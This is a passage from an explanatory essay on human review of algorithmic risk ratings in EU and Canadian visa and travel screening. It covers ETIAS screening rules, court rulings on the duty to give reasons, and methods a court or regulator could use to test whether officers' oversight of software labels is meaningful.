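The court had a practical reason for insisting on review. European Commission figures for 2018 and 2019 showed that reviewers had rejected the match for at least five out of six people the software identified. If the reviewers were right, at most about 17 per cent of the matches were correct. Many of the errors, such as flagging a passenger who shared a name with a suspect, were presumably easier to recognise than a wrong forecast of overstaying.

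The court was interpreting one directive on serious crime, so its judgment doesn't directly govern visa ratings. But it shows that judges can require more of human review than the power to override. If a court applied the same reasoning to visas, an agency would have to tell its officers what to check after a Red rating, and perhaps stop using ratings that officers had no useful way to check.

### ETIAS and the traveller who fits a profile

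The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will screen people who can visit most EU countries without a visa, such as Britons and Americans. The woman from Tunis needs a visa, so she would not use ETIAS, but a 2021 law provides for similar risk indicators in the EU's visa database. ETIAS applicants will fill in an online form and pay €20. Software will compare their answers with police and border databases, a watchlist and a set of screening rules. If nothing matches, the applicant will receive an authorisation automatically.

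The screening rules are an algorithm that compares each applicant with risk indicators. Staff will build these indicators from age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, level of education and type of job. They may not base an indicator on sex or age alone, or use information that reveals characteristics such as race or religion. The risks behind the indicators are based partly on statistics, including unusually high rates of overstaying in particular groups. Overstay rates are better evidence than refusals because the EU's Entry/Exit System records when travellers leave.

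When the software finds a match, a central unit at Frontex, the EU's border agency, checks whether the applicant's data correspond to the record or indicator. If they do, or if doubts remain, the application goes to a member state's national unit. The national unit may never refuse someone automatically because of a screening rule, and must assess the risk individually.

The central unit's check works well for a stolen passport, because the unit can see whether the number is on the list. For a screening rule, the check confirms only that the applicant fits the profile. If 8 per cent of the people who fit a profile overstay, compared with 2 per cent of all travellers, then even with a perfectly accurate check, 92 of every 100 people sent to the national unit under that profile would have left on time.

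Under ETIAS, the national unit can ask for more information or documents, and in exceptional cases for an interview, so it can look for evidence that a profile lacks, such as a record of leaving on time after earlier trips. If it is unsure, it can issue the authorisation with a note recommending a closer check at the border. Refused applicants can appeal. The unit must assess each person individually, but the law sets no minimum for what that assessment must include. The unit normally has 96 hours to decide, with more time if it asks for further information, and a busy reviewer might treat rereading the six facts that triggered the match as a sufficient assessment.

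ETIAS isn't operating yet, so nobody can observe what its reviewers will do. In July 2026, the European Commission told the consumer group Which? that it would set a start date "once all conditions are in place" (*European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos*). In October, *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites* (Corry, 2026) linked the latest delay to the Entry/Exit System, and *ETIAS* (Rowland, 2026) reported that a launch in 2026 was now unlikely.

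### Reasons that someone else can follow

Officials had to give reasons for their decisions long before they used risk software. Nistor's master's thesis at Lund University, *Algorithmic Decision-Making in EU Asylum Procedures* (2026), traces the EU's version of this duty to the rights to good administration and an effective remedy in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The duty can reveal that an officer hasn't checked a risk label, because an officer who knows only the label has little else to give as a reason.

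In 2020, the CJEU ruled on visa refusals based on unexplained objections from other governments, a problem similar to that of unexplained risk labels. Dutch officials had refused visas to an Egyptian man and a Syrian woman because Hungary and Germany objected, but the refusals didn't name those countries or explain their objections. The court held that a refusal must name the objecting country and the specific ground, along with the essence of its reasons where appropriate. Dutch judges couldn't review whether the objection was sound, but the applicants had to be able to challenge it in the country that made it. A court could treat a risk label similarly and require that the applicant be able to find out who can test it, even if the officer isn't the right person to do so.

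Canada's leading case on the reasons officials must give concerns Alexander Vavilov, who was born in Toronto to parents who turned out to be Russian spies. An official cancelled his certificate of citizenship, and in 2019 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled in his favour. It held that an administrative decision must be justified, transparent and intelligible. The official's reasoning must be coherent and fit the facts and the law. Judges can't supply good reasons that the official never gave, even if those reasons would justify the same outcome. The reasons may be short, but they must reflect how much is at stake for the person affected.

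A visa refusal that said only "the system rated this applicant high-risk" would have difficulty passing this test. Kémy Adé's refusal letter would too, because it cited invented robot-building work, and a decision is unreasonable if the official fundamentally misunderstood the evidence. *Vavilov* therefore gives officers a strong reason to look at the file, which fits Canada's practice of not showing them the software's analysis.

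Under *Vavilov*, courts review the written reasons, which may not be what produced the decision. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), a refused applicant complained about Chinook, the spreadsheet tool that Canadian officers use. The Federal Court replied that an officer had made the decision, and that the question was whether it was reasonable, regardless of any role AI had played. This is sensible if the reasons are good, but a coherent paragraph about weak family ties could come from an officer who studied the file or from one who guessed that the file was risky and picked a suitable template. *Vavilov* also does nothing about a bad forecast that rests on accurate facts, since a reason such as "I am not satisfied that she will leave" can be intelligible and still wrong.

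### How a court or regulator could tell

An agency will cite its procedures as proof that it complies with most of these rules. It can produce training records, a manual and a screen with an override button. Bauer observes that a regulator can see whether an agency has assigned and trained an overseer, but that this is a poor guide to whether the overseer can do the job. Override counts are little better, for the reasons given earlier.

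A regulator could find out whether a label in effect makes the decisions by running the test described earlier, in which only the label's colour changes. Suppose one group of officers reviews 200 past files labelled Green, and a similar group reviews the same files labelled Red. If the first group refuses 30 and the second refuses 70, the colour accounts for about 40 decisions. That result would be far better evidence under Article 22 or the British test than the difference in refusal rates at Croydon.

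The same experiment wouldn't show whether oversight is effective, because officers who ignored the colour and tossed a coin would pass it. To test oversight under Article 14, the regulator would need files with known errors, such as the planted files described earlier. The two tests could give conflicting results, since officers might be strongly influenced by the label and still catch many of its factual mistakes, as the call workers in Allegheny County did.

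Chatham House suggests that effective control depends on the reviewer having information from sources other than the AI, legal and actual authority to reject its results, and professional knowledge. A judge can ask whether an officer had these, even though a single refusal doesn't allow for an experiment. Computer logs could show which documents the officer opened and for how long. The judge could also ask what in the file would have led the officer to grant the visa despite the rating. An officer who checked the applicant's employment might answer that a confirmed return date would have been enough. If the officer can say only that the rating would have had to be Green, they had the authority to override it but no evidence to justify doing so.

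If the agency can't or won't supply the information, a court can hold that against it. Chatham House describes a Dutch case in which the government wouldn't show the court how software picked out welfare recipients for fraud investigations. The software didn't make the final decisions, but the judges still found a violation of the right to privacy because, without verifiable information, they couldn't tell whether the intrusion was necessary and proportionate.
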